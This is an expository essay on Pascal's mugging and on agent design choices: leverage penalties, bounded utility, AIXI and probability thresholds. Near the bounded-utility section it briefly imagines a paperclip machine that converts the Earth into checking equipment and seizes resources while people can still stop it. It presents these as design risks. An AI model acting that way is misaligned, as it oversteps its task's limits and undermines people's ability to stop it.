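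The agent needs both the leverage penalty and the factor 2^-K. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagines an agent that has only the leverage penalty and puts the chance of saving 3^^^3 people at exactly 1/3^^^3. It expects to save one life for five dollars, but it bargains and offers a penny to save 3^^^3/500 people instead. The mugger agrees, and the agent pays. The agent would also face infinitely many such hypotheses, for 3^^^3 people, 3^^^3 + 1 people and so on, each of which adds one expected life. The factor 2^-K makes this sum converge.

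Under a leverage penalty, an agent can still discover that it is in an important position. Yudkowsky estimates that the reachable universe could support about 10^80 centuries of life, all of which may depend on the hundred billion or so humans who have lived so far. The penalty puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at around 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, which the agent can get by looking around an ordinary room, because so few of the 10^80 centuries contain anything like that room.

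*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that a 1/N prior would put humanity's chance of doing anything about global warming at one in hundreds of billions or trillions, since a solution would affect everyone born later. But that is only the starting probability, and the evidence that we live before all those people raises it enormously. The essay's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that if the universe contains infinitely many people, everyone could be in a position to affect N others, and the counting argument fails. Yudkowsky replied that the trouble may then lie with infinity, which leaves the penalty dependent on an open question in cosmology.

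The mugger can also avoid a penalty based on the number of people by threatening something else. One commenter on the 2007 post suggested a factory farm with 3^^^^^3 pigs, and another suggested a single giant mind whose death would matter as much as 3^^^^3 human deaths. An agent that knows it could not have been a pig has no reason to divide the threat's probability by the number of pigs. Yudkowsky's 2013 version can count nodes in a network of causes and effects instead of people, so it also penalizes the threat to the pigs. It would penalize a threat of 3^^^^3 years of pain for one victim too, but not an offer of a single moment of pleasure 3^^^^3 times as good as an ordinary one.

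A Solomonoff prior does not already include this penalty. It reduces the probability of the agent's position only according to the number of bits needed to describe that position, and "the one person the operator talks to" is a short description even in a crowd of 3^^^^3. Another commenter noted that anyone who adds the penalty to the prior would have to accept Brandon Carter's Doomsday Argument, in which our early place in human history is evidence that not many more people will follow us.

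### Pascal's Muggle

The penalty is so severe that the agent may be unable to learn the truth. Bayes' rule can be written as

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the mugger does something so astonishing that the ratio is 10^30. The odds rise from 1/3^^^^3 to 10^30/3^^^^3, so the hypothesis remains practically impossible. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of human experience could not supply a ratio above 10^(10^26), which is still nowhere near enough. The chance that the agent's neurons have rearranged themselves by accident to fake the whole experience will always be higher than 1/3^^^^3.

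He called such an agent Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. In his dialogue, the mugger tears a gap in the sky. The agent accepts that the mugger may run the universe, but remains certain that he won't save a googolplex of people for five dollars. A few days later, a colleague shows the agent some simple equations for dark energy that fit petabytes of telescope data. The agent rejects them because they would let our descendants create a googolplex of people, which would give people alive today more influence than its prior allows. The second case is more damaging because the agent is rejecting well-supported physics rather than a mugger's claim backed by magic.

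Yudkowsky noticed that the agent might act sensibly despite its beliefs. If the gap in the sky has a likelihood ratio of a billion, the probability that the mugger will save 3^^^3 people rises from 1/3^^^3 to 10^9/3^^^3. The expected gain is then a billion lives, so the agent pays. It would value an offer of 3^^^4 lives the same, because the expected gain depends only on the strength of the evidence.

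That calculation omits the complexity penalty, 2^-K. With both penalties, the expected gain is 2^-K times the likelihood ratio. If 2^-K is 10^-4,000,000, evidence with a ratio of 10^30 raises the gain only to 10^-3,999,970 lives, so the agent keeps its money even when the evidence is a burning sky.

A large stake can also make up for a small probability only when the stake is part of the decision. Suppose someone offers the agent a ten-dollar bet on whether an undiscovered law of nature will keep our descendants from becoming so numerous. Only ten dollars depend on the bet, so the agent would bet on such a law at almost any odds, without any evidence that it exists.

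Yudkowsky was uneasy about an agent that hands over money while almost certain that this does no good, and he proposed a fix. A well-calibrated agent should hardly ever see strong evidence for something it gave a probability of 10^-100. If it does, it should question its prior and the apparent strength of the evidence instead of updating mechanically. He called this reaction "You turned into a cat", a private joke. In his version of the dialogue, he first refuses to pay the mugger, then sees the sky open, admits that he may have been wrong about the prior, and pays.

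The mugger in the dialogue has a good reply. If M is the mugger's claim and E is the sky opening, the laws of probability require that

P(M) ≥ P(E) × P(M given E).

An agent that gives E a chance of 10^-20, and would give M a chance of one in a hundred after seeing E, must give M a chance of at least 10^-22 now. With 3^^^3 lives at stake, that chance is more than enough to make the agent pay before it sees E. Yudkowsky accepts that refusing is incoherent but defends it as a result of limited computing power. He compares it to a mathematician who gives a theorem even odds, sees a lemma that implies it, and then gives the theorem and the lemma together a probability of 90%.

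The comparison is not convincing, because the mathematician had not thought of the lemma, whereas the agent has already imagined the sky opening and knows how it would react. Yudkowsky also argues, correctly, that an agent must give some hypotheses minuscule probabilities for the total to stay at 1, but a complexity-based prior keeps the total at 1 without giving so simple a claim a probability as low as 1/3^^^3. An agent that can change its mind after seeing the sky open does not really have the leverage penalty, and its expected stake grows with N again. Yudkowsky conceded that the repair was formally underspecified and called the whole problem "wide-open".

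Other critics object to basing probabilities on utilities. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* treats the penalty as a crude hack that adjusts probabilities to suit a utility function. Hanson's counting argument partly answers this objection by giving a reason for the 1/N that has nothing to do with how the agent should act. The answer is only partial because nobody has shown that an agent should treat itself as a random draw from everyone in a hypothetical world.

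### Credibility that falls with the claim

Most people who refuse the mugger do so because they think he is lying, and a liar can name a large number as easily as a small one. One commenter on the 2007 post would worry about a threat to kill one person over $5,000, worry about a tenth as much if the threat were to kill 1,000 people, and ignore a threat to kill a million. If worry measures probability times deaths, the commenter considered the second threat about one ten-thousandth as likely as the first, although it would kill 1,000 times as many people.

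*Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* compares how fast credibility could fall as the stakes grow. If a claim about N lives has probability c/N^a, with c and a constant, its expected stake is c × N^(1−a) lives. When a is 1/2, a claim about a trillion lives has an expected stake of a million times c, and the mugger can always succeed by naming a large enough number. When a is 1, the expected stake is c for every claim, and the agent pays if c is worth more than five dollars. Larger claims become less persuasive only if credibility falls faster than 1/N.

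Credibility must fall even faster for an agent that adds up the possibilities for every whole number N. If it falls as c/N², each N contributes c/N to the total, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Credibility must therefore fall slightly faster than 1/N².

The essay argues for a fall of exactly 1/N, because if credibility falls faster, a mugger can replace one $20 demand with 2,000 demands for a penny, each with a smaller and more believable promise. The agent might then accept the small deals and refuse the large one, although the totals are the same. But this need not be a mistake. A series of small promises is more trustworthy than one big one, because a mugger who breaks the first promise loses the chance to collect the other 1,999 pennies.

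A complexity-based prior cannot produce even a 1/N fall. Let M now mean that the mugger has the powers he claims over 3^^^^3 people, and let S be his statement that he does. Then

P(M given S) = P(M and S) / P(S) ≥ P(M and S),

because P(S) is at most 1. Liars make S more common, but they can't push its probability above 1. Under a Solomonoff prior, P(M and S) is at least about 2^-K, less a modest number of bits for specifying 3^^^^3. The mugger's credibility therefore can't fall much below 10^-4,000,000, if that is the value of 2^-K, no matter how many liars there are.

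In practice it may hardly fall at all. A hypothesis about a liar has to specify the number he names, which takes about as many bits as specifying the number of people a real operator could kill. As the number becomes more complex, both hypotheses become less probable by roughly the same factor. Liars who favor huge numbers would lower the ratio between them somewhat, but never below the limit above.

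Yudkowsky gave the commenter a similar answer, that he could accept such tiny probabilities but "can't be using Solomonoff induction" to arrive at them. He added that the first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They could not dismiss the possibility on the ground that it would kill too many people, because events don't become rarer in proportion to the harm they do. The example is decisive against a rule that lowers the probability of every disaster, but much weaker against a rule about what people say, because the physicists were not relying on the word of someone with a motive to exaggerate. A designer could add a rule about what people say by hand, but for claims about 3^^^^3 people it would create another Muggle, unable to believe a truthful speaker whatever evidence he offered.

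### Hypotheses the agent thinks of itself

A rule that discounts claims by speakers who may be lying has no effect on hypotheses an agent comes up with itself. For example, an agent might suspect, without anyone telling it, that typing QWERTYUIOP will decide the fate of 3^^^^3 people.

The time penalty does apply, since it depends only on how long the hypothetical world takes to compute. It would stop the agent from worrying about the 3^^^^3 people, but might convince the agent that it lives in a simulation of its own mind that takes few steps to compute. The agent could then neglect everyone outside the room, because computing them in detail would take too many steps.

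The leverage penalty also applies to the agent's own hypotheses, because it depends on the agent's position and not on anyone's honesty. The QWERTYUIOP hypothesis contributes at most about 2^-K expected lives, however many people it involves. The penalty's weakness is that it limits the share of people who have such influence, but not the number of people.

A LessWrong post, *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, uses this to argue that expected utility still fails to converge if utility is proportional to the number of lives. If there are N copies of the agent and one of them meets a real operator with power over the rest, that favors a policy of paying. But there might instead be N copies and no operator, only liars who approach a small fraction of the copies. This is far more probable, and the five dollars that each of those copies would lose add up to a reason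 to refuse. There might also be N² copies, N of whom meet real operators with power over N people each, which favors paying. A world of N² copies with only liars favors refusing, and so on. The post compares the total to 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which never settles.

The leverage penalty avoids this series by treating the agent as a random draw from the people in its world. According to the post, an agent that adds up everyone's welfare should instead give more weight to worlds with more people. Suppose a world is equally likely to have one inhabitant or two, and every inhabitant can bet on the number. A correct bet on two pays out twice, once to each inhabitant, so the agent should accept odds of up to 2 to 1. By the same reasoning, a world with N inhabitants counts N times as much, which cancels the penalty's factor of 1/N.

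Yudkowsky's own picture of reality would prevent this. He imagines that every computable universe gets 2^-K of "magical reality fluid", divided among all its causal nodes, so that a person in a universe of 3^^^3 nodes is only very slightly real. He chose the silly name to mark his own confusion. According to the post, expected utility does converge if each experience counts in proportion to its share of some fixed total and no experience is infinitely good or bad. But the agent's utility function is then bounded.

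## Bounding the utility function

A designer can also leave the prior unchanged and give the agent a bounded utility function. With any bound, de Blanc's theorems no longer apply, but the agent will refuse the mugger only if the bound is low enough compared with the value of what he asks for.

### The most a claim can add

Suppose that every outcome has a utility between 0 and B. If the mugger's claim is true, the best that paying can do is turn an outcome worth 0 into one worth B. A claim with probability p therefore adds at most pB to the expected utility of paying. If paying costs c, the agent refuses whenever pB is less than c, or equivalently whenever

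p < c/B.

Suppose the bound B is 1 and the five dollars are worth 10^-9, a billionth of the distance between the worst outcome and the best. An agent that gives the mugger's claim a probability of 10^-20 expects to gain at most 10^-20 by paying, and the five dollars are worth 100 billion times as much. Replacing 3^^^^3 with a larger number doesn't help the mugger, because the gain can't exceed B. He needs evidence that raises the probability of his claim above one in a billion.

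Unlike Pascal's Muggle, this agent can learn from such evidence, because bounding its utility function leaves its prior unchanged. If the sky opens and that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10^30, the odds in the mugger's favor rise from 10^-20 to 10^10, so the agent believes him and pays.

The limit also covers hypotheses that the agent comes up with on its own. If the suspicion about typing QWERTYUIOP and all others like it have a combined probability below c/B, they cannot reverse a preference worth c, however many lives they involve. Under a Solomonoff prior, their combined probability could well be higher than one in a billion. They would then have some influence on the agent's decisions, but at most their combined probability times B.

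The utility function needs a lower bound as well as an upper one. Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat, and an agent with no lower bound would still pay him. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) find a lower bound especially hard to accept, because further years of a bad life seem no less bad than earlier ones. A designer who sets a lower bound must accept that torturing 3^^^3 people is hardly worse than torturing some far smaller number.

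### A curve that levels off

A simple function with a ceiling of 1 is

U(n) = 1 − e^(−n/k),

where n is the number of lives saved, e is about 2.718, and k is a scale that the designer chooses. Plotted against n, it starts at 0 and rises almost as a straight line with a slope of 1/k. It bends at around n = k and then runs ever closer to a horizontal line at height 1, which it never touches.

If k is 10 billion, saving one life is worth 10^-10, and saving a million is worth almost exactly a million times as much. Saving 10 billion lives is worth 0.63, saving 20 billion is worth 0.86, and saving 100 billion is worth 0.99995. Saving a trillion is worth only about 4 × 10^-44 less than the maximum of 1, so saving 3^^^^3 lives instead can add no more than that.

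Other curves level off more slowly. The function n/(n + k) has the same ceiling, but with the same k it gives a trillion lives a value of 0.99, which leaves a hundredth of the scale for everything larger. An agent that already expected to save a trillion lives would give up far more for a chance to save 3^^^^3 under this function than under the exponential one. How the agent treats enormous numbers therefore depends on the shape of the curve as well as the height of its ceiling.

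### Bounded value in reinforcement learning and AIXI

Hutter's original AIXI already has a bound of this kind. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter write its value as an expected sum of rewards, each multiplied by a discount. The rewards come from a finite set and the discounts have a finite sum, so no stream of rewards can be worth more than the largest reward times that sum.

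Reinforcement learning commonly uses a constant discount factor, which makes the upper bound on utility easy to calculate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the bound is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100. A mugger who asks for 0.01 units of reward can promise at most the maximum reward forever, so the agent refuses if it thinks the probability that he will keep his promise is below one in 10,000. With a discount factor of 0.999999, the bound is a million, and the agent refuses only if that probability is below one in 100 million. An agent that discounts the future less is easier to mug, and without discounting there is no bound.

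Because a reward signal is a crude way to tell a machine what to pursue, Wyeth and Hutter let AIXI maximize any continuous utility function of its history, the endless record of its actions and perceptions. A utility function is continuous if a long enough initial stretch of any history determines the utility to within any chosen margin. They prove that a best policy exists for every such function.

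If an agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, a continuous utility function must be bounded. Suppose one had no upper limit. The first step can go in only finitely many ways. If utility had an upper limit after each of them, the highest of those limits would apply to every history, so there must be at least one first step after which utility has no upper limit. The same reasoning gives a second step after which it has no upper limit, then a third, and so on. These steps form one infinite history with some definite utility, say 7. By continuity, every history that shares a long enough beginning with it has a utility between 6 and 8. This contradicts how we chose the steps, since utility has no upper limit after any such beginning. The same argument rules out a function with no lower limit.

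In mathematical terms, the space of histories is compact, and a continuous function on a compact space is always bounded. The argument fails if a single perception can be any whole number, because the first step then has infinitely many possible outcomes. For example, if an agent's utility equals the next number on its screen, its utility function is continuous but unbounded.

An unbounded function of a history made of 0s and 1s must be discontinuous somewhere. Suppose the utility of a history is the number of 1s before the first 0. The history 1110… has a utility of 3, and there is no upper limit because a history can start with any number of 1s. This function is discontinuous at the history that consists of 1s forever. Whatever finite value that history gets, histories that match it for a million steps and then show a 0 have a utility of a million, and those that match it for a billion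 steps have a utility of a billion. No initial run of 1s determines the utility even roughly. De Blanc's theorem applies to this function, so under a Solomonoff prior an agent that has seen only 1s can't calculate a finite expected utility for any policy.

A bounded utility function can still be discontinuous. In the example where the agent always does better by waiting one more step, acting at step t has utility 1 − 1/t and never acting has utility 0. Every utility lies between 0 and 1, so expected utilities are finite, but there is no best policy.

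Wyeth and Hutter also had to account for programs that predict the agent's perceptions for a while and then stop producing output, which AIXI's prior includes because no algorithm can filter them all out. The usual interpretation is that the agent dies when the output stops, in which case the utility function must also assign values to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the missing output might instead represent ignorance about what comes next, and they study an agent that assumes the worst continuation. If utility had no lower bound, a single such program, however improbable, would give every policy an expected utility of minus infinity. If utilities lie between 0 and B, a program with a weight of 2^-n that stops producing output can lower expected utility by at most B × 2^-n.

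The compactness proof shows only that a preference must be bounded if finite stretches of experience can determine it to any desired accuracy. It does not show that large numbers of lives have diminishing value. A preference for as many happy lives as possible over the whole future cannot be determined in this way, so a designer who used this framework would have to replace it with one whose utility levels off.

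### Where to put the ceiling

In the LessWrong discussion *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?*, one participant says that anyone designing an agent from scratch can choose a bounded utility function, which essentially prevents Pascal's mugging. Another replies that the bounds are arbitrary and that the mugging still works if they are wide enough. The formula c/B supports the reply, because if B is 10^30 times the value of five dollars, a claim with a probability of 10^-20 can still be worth paying for.

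The exponential function illustrates the designer's trade-off. If five dollars could otherwise save a thousandth of a life, its utility is about 0.001/k, and the agent refuses any claim with a probability below that. With k at 10 billion, the cutoff is 10^-13. This is low enough for the agent to take a one-in-a-trillion risk to the whole population seriously, but high enough for it to refuse Bostrom's mugger, to whom Pascal gave odds of one in 10^16.

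If k is too small, the agent stops caring about additional lives even within the world's actual population. With k at a million, it would rather save 20 million people for certain than have a 99.9999% chance of saving all eight billion. If k is very large, the agent becomes willing to act on very small probabilities.

A commenter raised this kind of objection to *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum post that defends bounded utility. The commenter argued that a bound low enough to matter in practice makes the agent insensitive to scale, while one as high as the numbers people write in up-arrow notation might as well not exist. The post's author replied that their own bound is above anything they hope for even if advanced AI turns out well, but not wildly above it.

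There is more room between those extremes than the commenter allowed. If k were 10^100 centuries of life, the agent would value amounts up to 10^80 centuries, Yudkowsky's estimate for the whole reachable universe, almost exactly in proportion to their size. It would still refuse the mugger in the original story, whose claim has a probability of 10^-4,000,000, as it would for any k below about 10^3,999,997. But with k at 10^100, an agent that assigned a stranger's claim a probability of 10^-20 would pay, and it would also act on any hypothesis of its own simple enough to be that probable. The bound protects the agent only from claims whose probability is small compared with 1/k.

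Defenders can also answer the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that a designer can derive the bound from the gambles the agent ought to refuse. Suppose that an expected-utility maximizer would not give up five dollars for a one-in-10^20 chance of anything. Then no outcome can improve on its present situation by more than about 10^20 times the utility of five dollars, since otherwise it would accept the gamble. The argument works only if the agent should maximize expected utility, which people who would rather ignore small probabilities deny.

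### Refusing vast gains

Beckstead and Thomas describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years but is only 99.9% likely to work. The next ticket gives 100 years and is 99.9% as likely to work as the one before, and so on. Each swap seems worth making, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

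An agent whose utility is proportional to years accepts every swap. An agent with the exponential function, and k set to 10 billion years, stops after 11 swaps. It then has about a 98.9% chance of getting 100 billion years. It turns down the next swap, for a trillion years, because the extra 0.1% risk would lower its expected utility more than the additional 900 billion years would raise it.

Beckstead and Thomas call an agent timid if it will sometimes refuse any increase in a payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny fall in its probability. A reckless agent will give up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of a sufficiently large one. They show that every theory must be timid or reckless unless it allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. An agent that maximizes expected value is timid exactly when there is a ceiling on the value it assigns to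 outcomes.

Stopping at 100 billion years doesn't seem especially foolish, but Beckstead and Thomas give a harder case, which involves no small probabilities. An agent chooses between two bets on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives 10^10 years of happy life and tails gives an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives 10^80 years of happy life and tails gives an hour and one second of misery. If the utility of 10^10 years is already close enough to the upper bound, a bounded agent takes the first bet. It gives up a 50% chance of 10^70 times as much happy life to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

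A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* also objected that a bounded utility function can recommend a plan that gives everyone worse prospects. Suppose that a trillion people are in danger and k is 10 billion lives. One plan is certain to save 99% of them, chosen at random. Another has a 99.9% chance of saving them all and otherwise saves nobody. Each person faces a 1% risk of death under the first plan and a 0.1% risk under the second, so all of them would vote for the second. The agent chooses the first, because saving 990 billion people is worth almost 1 and the second plan is worth 0.999. Unbounded functions that flatten out as numbers grow can also produce such conflicts, but a bounded function always produces them once the numbers are large enough.

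Defenders accept these costs because they think that unbounded utility is worse. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* relies on a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee that an agent with unbounded utility will accept an endless series of bets that together guarantee a loss. A simple series of this kind uses a coin that someone tosses until it first lands tails:

| Bet | The agent loses | The agent wins |
|---|---|---|
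| 1 | 1 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 3 if it is on toss 2 |
| 2 | 4 if it is on toss 2 | 9 if it is on toss 3 |
| 3 | 10 if it is on toss 3 | 21 if it is on toss 4 |

In each later bet, the possible loss is one more than the previous bet's prize, and the prize is one more than twice the possible loss. The prize is half as likely as the loss, so every bet has a positive expected value. But if the first tails comes on toss 3, the agent wins 9 on the second bet and loses 10 on the third. It ends up one unit down whichever toss gives the first tails. An agent with a bounded utility function avoids this loss because the stakes roughly double from one bet to the next, and eventually no outcome is good enough to serve as the prize.

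Nobody can make infinitely many bets, and the post admits it has no fully satisfying answer to this objection. But cutting the series short only replaces the certain loss with a Pascalian offer. An agent that takes just the first 20 bets loses one unit almost every time and has about a one in two million chance of winning some three million.

Another commenter compared the argument to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 and so on, which has no definite sum. Mathematicians do not conclude from such series that there is a largest whole number. This is a fair reply to the claim that McGee's bets prove that utility is bounded, but a machine whose expected utilities form such a series would still need a way to choose.

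Beckstead and Thomas add that reckless agents tend to become obsessed with infinite payoffs. An agent that will give up any finite good for a tiny chance of a large enough finite one should want the same tiny chance of an infinite good at least as much. They imagine that our descendants are almost certain that no infinite payoff is possible. Reckless descendants would probably still put nearly all their resources into looking for one instead of building an extremely good finite world.

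The forum post describes introspection as at least as persuasive as the mathematics. When its writer tries to imagine an ideal world, each improvement seems to bring it closer to an optimum. By contrast, someone who cared only about the number of paperclips would value each additional paperclip as much as the last. Such introspection is weak evidence about 10^80 lives, which nobody can picture, but it is relevant to a designer who wants a machine to share people's actual preferences.

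### Doubts about the bound

An agent may also be unsure whether its utility should have a bound. Suppose that it is 99% confident in a bounded function and 1% confident in one that counts every life equally, and that it averages the two according to its confidence. The average is

0.99 × bounded utility + 0.01 × number of lives,

which has no ceiling. The mugger's offer of 3^^^^3 lives is now worth a hundredth of what it was worth to the original agent. That removes two digits from a number that had lost four million already, so the agent pays.

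Greater confidence doesn't help, because a weight of one in a trillion would remove only 12 digits. Nor does it matter how the agent converts between the units of the two theories. Beckstead and Thomas assume that each theory ranks gambles by expected utility, that the agent does so too, and that it never goes against a preference on which all its theories agree, or which some hold and none oppose. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with a positive weight for each. One unbounded function makes the whole sum unbounded. (This leaves aside the special case in which two unbounded theories cancel each other out.)

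The same can happen to an agent that is certain its utility is bounded but unsure how high the bound is. If it assigns probability 1/2 to a bound of 1, 1/4 to a bound of 4, 1/8 to a bound of 16 and so on, the upper limit on its average utility is 1/2 + 1 + 2 + 4 + …, which is infinite. To keep the average bounded, the probabilities have to fall faster than the bounds grow.

Defenders reply that the average is the agent's real utility function, so the designer has to bound the average. If the average has no ceiling, the agent never had a bounded utility function. This reply is adequate for a machine whose utility function is written into its code, since the designer's doubts don't affect its calculations. It helps less with a machine that must learn its values from people, because people will disagree and some think that every life counts equally. The designer would have to exclude that view,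 or replace it with a bounded version, before the machine had evaluated the arguments for it.

The other option is to stop averaging across theories. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, examines the rule that people should handle moral uncertainty as expected value theory handles uncertainty about facts, and notes that improbable possibilities dominate under this rule as they do under that theory. Beckstead and Thomas mention an alternative on which the agent follows the theory it finds most credible. This would protect the agent that is 99% confident in a bound, but not an agent that found the unbounded theory slightly more credible than the bounded one.

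### When little else is at stake

The cutoff c/B falls as c falls, so an agent for whom ordinary things have almost no value is easy to mug. Suppose that a billion years of happy life are worth 0.80, a googol years (10^100) are worth 0.99, and the ceiling is 1. Someone who has already lived 4^^^^4 happy years is so close to the ceiling that five dollars could add perhaps 10^-50. A stranger tells this person that most of those memories are false, that they have really lived only a billion years, inside a simulation, and that for five dollars the stranger will extend their life to a googol years.

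If the story is true, paying raises the person's utility from 0.80 to 0.99. A gain of 0.19 at odds of one in 10^20 is worth far more than 10^-50, so the person pays. The stranger can succeed without naming an enormous number, simply by describing a possibility in which the person's utility is still far below its upper bound.

One way to block this is to have the utility function count only future years, so that past years never use up any of the scale. But the agent would then disagree with its later selves. Today it would see little difference between one googol years and two, but after the first googol, its later self would see the second as worth nearly the whole scale. An agent able to rewrite itself would want its later selves to keep its present values, so it would change its utility function to stop discarding past years.

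The same thing can happen without a stranger. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia with a well-documented happy past, whose historians cannot quite rule out that an earlier generation forged the records to hide a history of suffering. With k at 10 billion, a past with a trillion good lives multiplies the value of each further life by e^-100, or about 4 × 10^-44. If the records are false and there were no good lives, a further life has its full value of 10^-10. An agent might have to choose between an act that saves one person only if the records are false and an act that saves 10 billion people only if they are true. If it gave the forgery a probability of one in a million, it would choose to save the one person, and it would still do so if the probability were one in 10^33.

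An improbable hypothesis again dominates the agent's decisions, but this one describes a smaller world than the agent expects instead of a larger one. This could also be a serious problem for an agent with a Solomonoff prior. If such an agent came to believe that the universe contains 3^^^3 happy people, it would make nearly all its decisions as if the universe didn't contain that many.

Some defenders see nothing wrong with this, since they think it is reasonable to create good things where they are still scarce. With the exponential function, if the agent is sure how many good lives exist elsewhere, those lives reduce the value of all its options by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. The problem then arises only when the agent is uncertain of the number, as any real agent would be.

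A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* described the approach to the ceiling as "utility death", in which an agent cares less and less about each new thing. A machine near the ceiling might still keep acting. Suppose its utility is 1 if it has made at least a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. Once it has made them, it is 99.9999% sure that it counted correctly. It could become 99.99999% sure by turning the rest of the Earth into equipment for checking the count. This would raise its expected utility by less than a millionth, but its utility function assigns no penalty to using up the Earth, so c is zero and any gain is enough.

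Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website for their book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. An AI might satisfy most of its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant, but if a single preference were not fully satisfied, it would still want all the remaining resources for that one. The exponential function creates the same incentive at every point, because it never reaches its ceiling and more is always slightly better.

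There are partial remedies. A goal with a deadline, such as delivering milk within ten minutes, gives the machine no reason to keep checking after the time is up. Trying to take over the Earth might also provoke people to stop the machine, which could reduce its certainty by more than the checking would add, at least while people were still able to stop it. The designer could instead penalize the use of further resources. A penalty of one millionth would stop the paperclip machine, if the designer had thought of every resource it might use.

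## Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Most people who refuse the mugger think his story is too unlikely to bother with. A designer can build this reaction into the decision rule without changing the agent's prior or utility function. When the agent makes a choice, it then treats any outcome with a probability below a set threshold as impossible.

### Dropping improbable outcomes

In its simplest form, with a threshold of t, the rule has four steps:

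1. List the possible outcomes of each action, with their probabilities.
2. Delete every outcome with a probability below t.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Use these probabilities to calculate each action's expected utility, and take the action with the highest.

In Bostrom's story, Pascal gives the mugger's promise a probability of 10^-16. An agent in his place with the threshold t set at 10^-15 ignores the outcome in which it gets 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so it considers only the loss of its wallet. Promising a larger reward doesn't help the mugger, because the agent ignores outcomes below the threshold regardless of their utility. The same rule applies to hypotheses the agent comes up with itself, so it can also ignore the suspicion that typing QWERTYUIOP will decide the fate of 3^^^^3 people.

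The rule also keeps expected utility finite. At most 1/t outcomes of an action can have a probability of t or more, so the sums that diverged in de Blanc's theorems have finitely many terms. In the St. Petersburg game, where each possible prize adds 1 to the expected winnings, a threshold of 10^-15 leaves only the first 49 prizes, so the game is worth about 49 instead of an infinite amount.

Unlike Pascal's Muggle, this agent can still learn that the mugger is honest, because it ignores improbable outcomes only when it makes a choice and keeps its beliefs intact. If the sky opens and the probability of his story rises above t, the agent takes the story into account again. But its utility function is still unbounded, so a mugger who becomes just believable enough to pass the threshold can succeed by promising a large enough payoff. Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*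 that an agent with a threshold just below one in 2 quadrillion would give up any certain good for a one in 2 quadrillion chance of something sufficiently better.

### Outcomes, states and tails

Instead of deleting outcomes, a designer could have the agent delete improbable states of the world, or cut off the best and worst ends of each action's range of outcomes. Kosonen compares these versions on two gambles, using an unrealistically high threshold of 3% to keep the arithmetic simple. A machine draws a whole number from 1 to 100:

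| Number drawn | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | $10 | $10 |
| 50 | $10 | $100 |
| 51 | $100 | $100 |
| 52 to 100 | nothing | nothing |

B is never worse than A, and it pays $90 more if the number is 50.

An agent that deletes low-probability outcomes chooses A. The $100 prize has a probability of 1% under A and 2% under B, so the agent ignores it in both. Among the remaining outcomes, A has 50 chances in 99 of paying $10, which is worth $5.05, and B has 49 chances in 98, which is worth $5. The agent values A more because it counts A's extra 1% chance of $10 but ignores B's extra 1% chance of $100.

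An agent that cuts off the tails ranks each gamble's outcomes from worst to best and removes 3% of the probability from each end. This leaves both gambles with a 46% chance of nothing and a 48% chance of $10, so they tie. If the agent breaks ties by ordinary expected utility, it chooses B.

An agent that deletes states ignores the table's two middle rows, which have a probability of 1% each. The gambles pay the same in the other two rows, so the agent breaks the tie by also choosing B. If each gamble instead has its own machine, a state is a pair of numbers, and every kind of pair in which either gamble pays $100 has a probability below 3%. Once the agent ignores those pairs, A is worth $5.05 and B $5, so it switches to A, although neither gamble's odds have changed. The agent that cuts off the tails still chooses B, because it considers only each gamble's own odds.

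Deleting states can also make preferences circular. In another of Kosonen's examples, the threshold is 2% and a machine again draws a number from 1 to 100. Gamble X pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2 and otherwise nothing, Y always pays $10, and Z pays $1,000 on a 1 and otherwise $1. The agent prefers X to Y, because a 2% chance is just large enough to count and makes X worth $20. It prefers Y to Z, because it ignores Z's 1% chance of $1,000. But it prefers Z to X. These two gambles pay the same on a 1 but not on a 2, so the agent treats the two numbers as separate states, each with a probability of 1%, and ignores both. On every other number, Z pays $1 and X pays nothing. The philosopher Pietro Cibinel argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) that anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a procedure for deciding which ones to ignore. He argues that every such procedure leads either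 to circular preferences or to fanatical choices as bad as those of ordinary expected utility theory.

Cutting off the tails avoids these problems, but the agent may still pay the mugger. Suppose that an agent gives itself a 1% chance of going to heaven, for reasons unrelated to the mugger, and its threshold is 0.1%. The best 0.1% of its possible futures are then all in heaven. The mugger's 1,000 quadrillion happy days fall outside the tails, so the agent counts them in full and pays. A designer can prevent this by having the agent cut off the tails of the difference an action makes compared with doing nothing. Kosonen notes that such a rule must sometimes prefer a gamble with plainly worse odds, one that is less likely to reach some level of value and no more likely to reach any other.

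### Where to put the threshold

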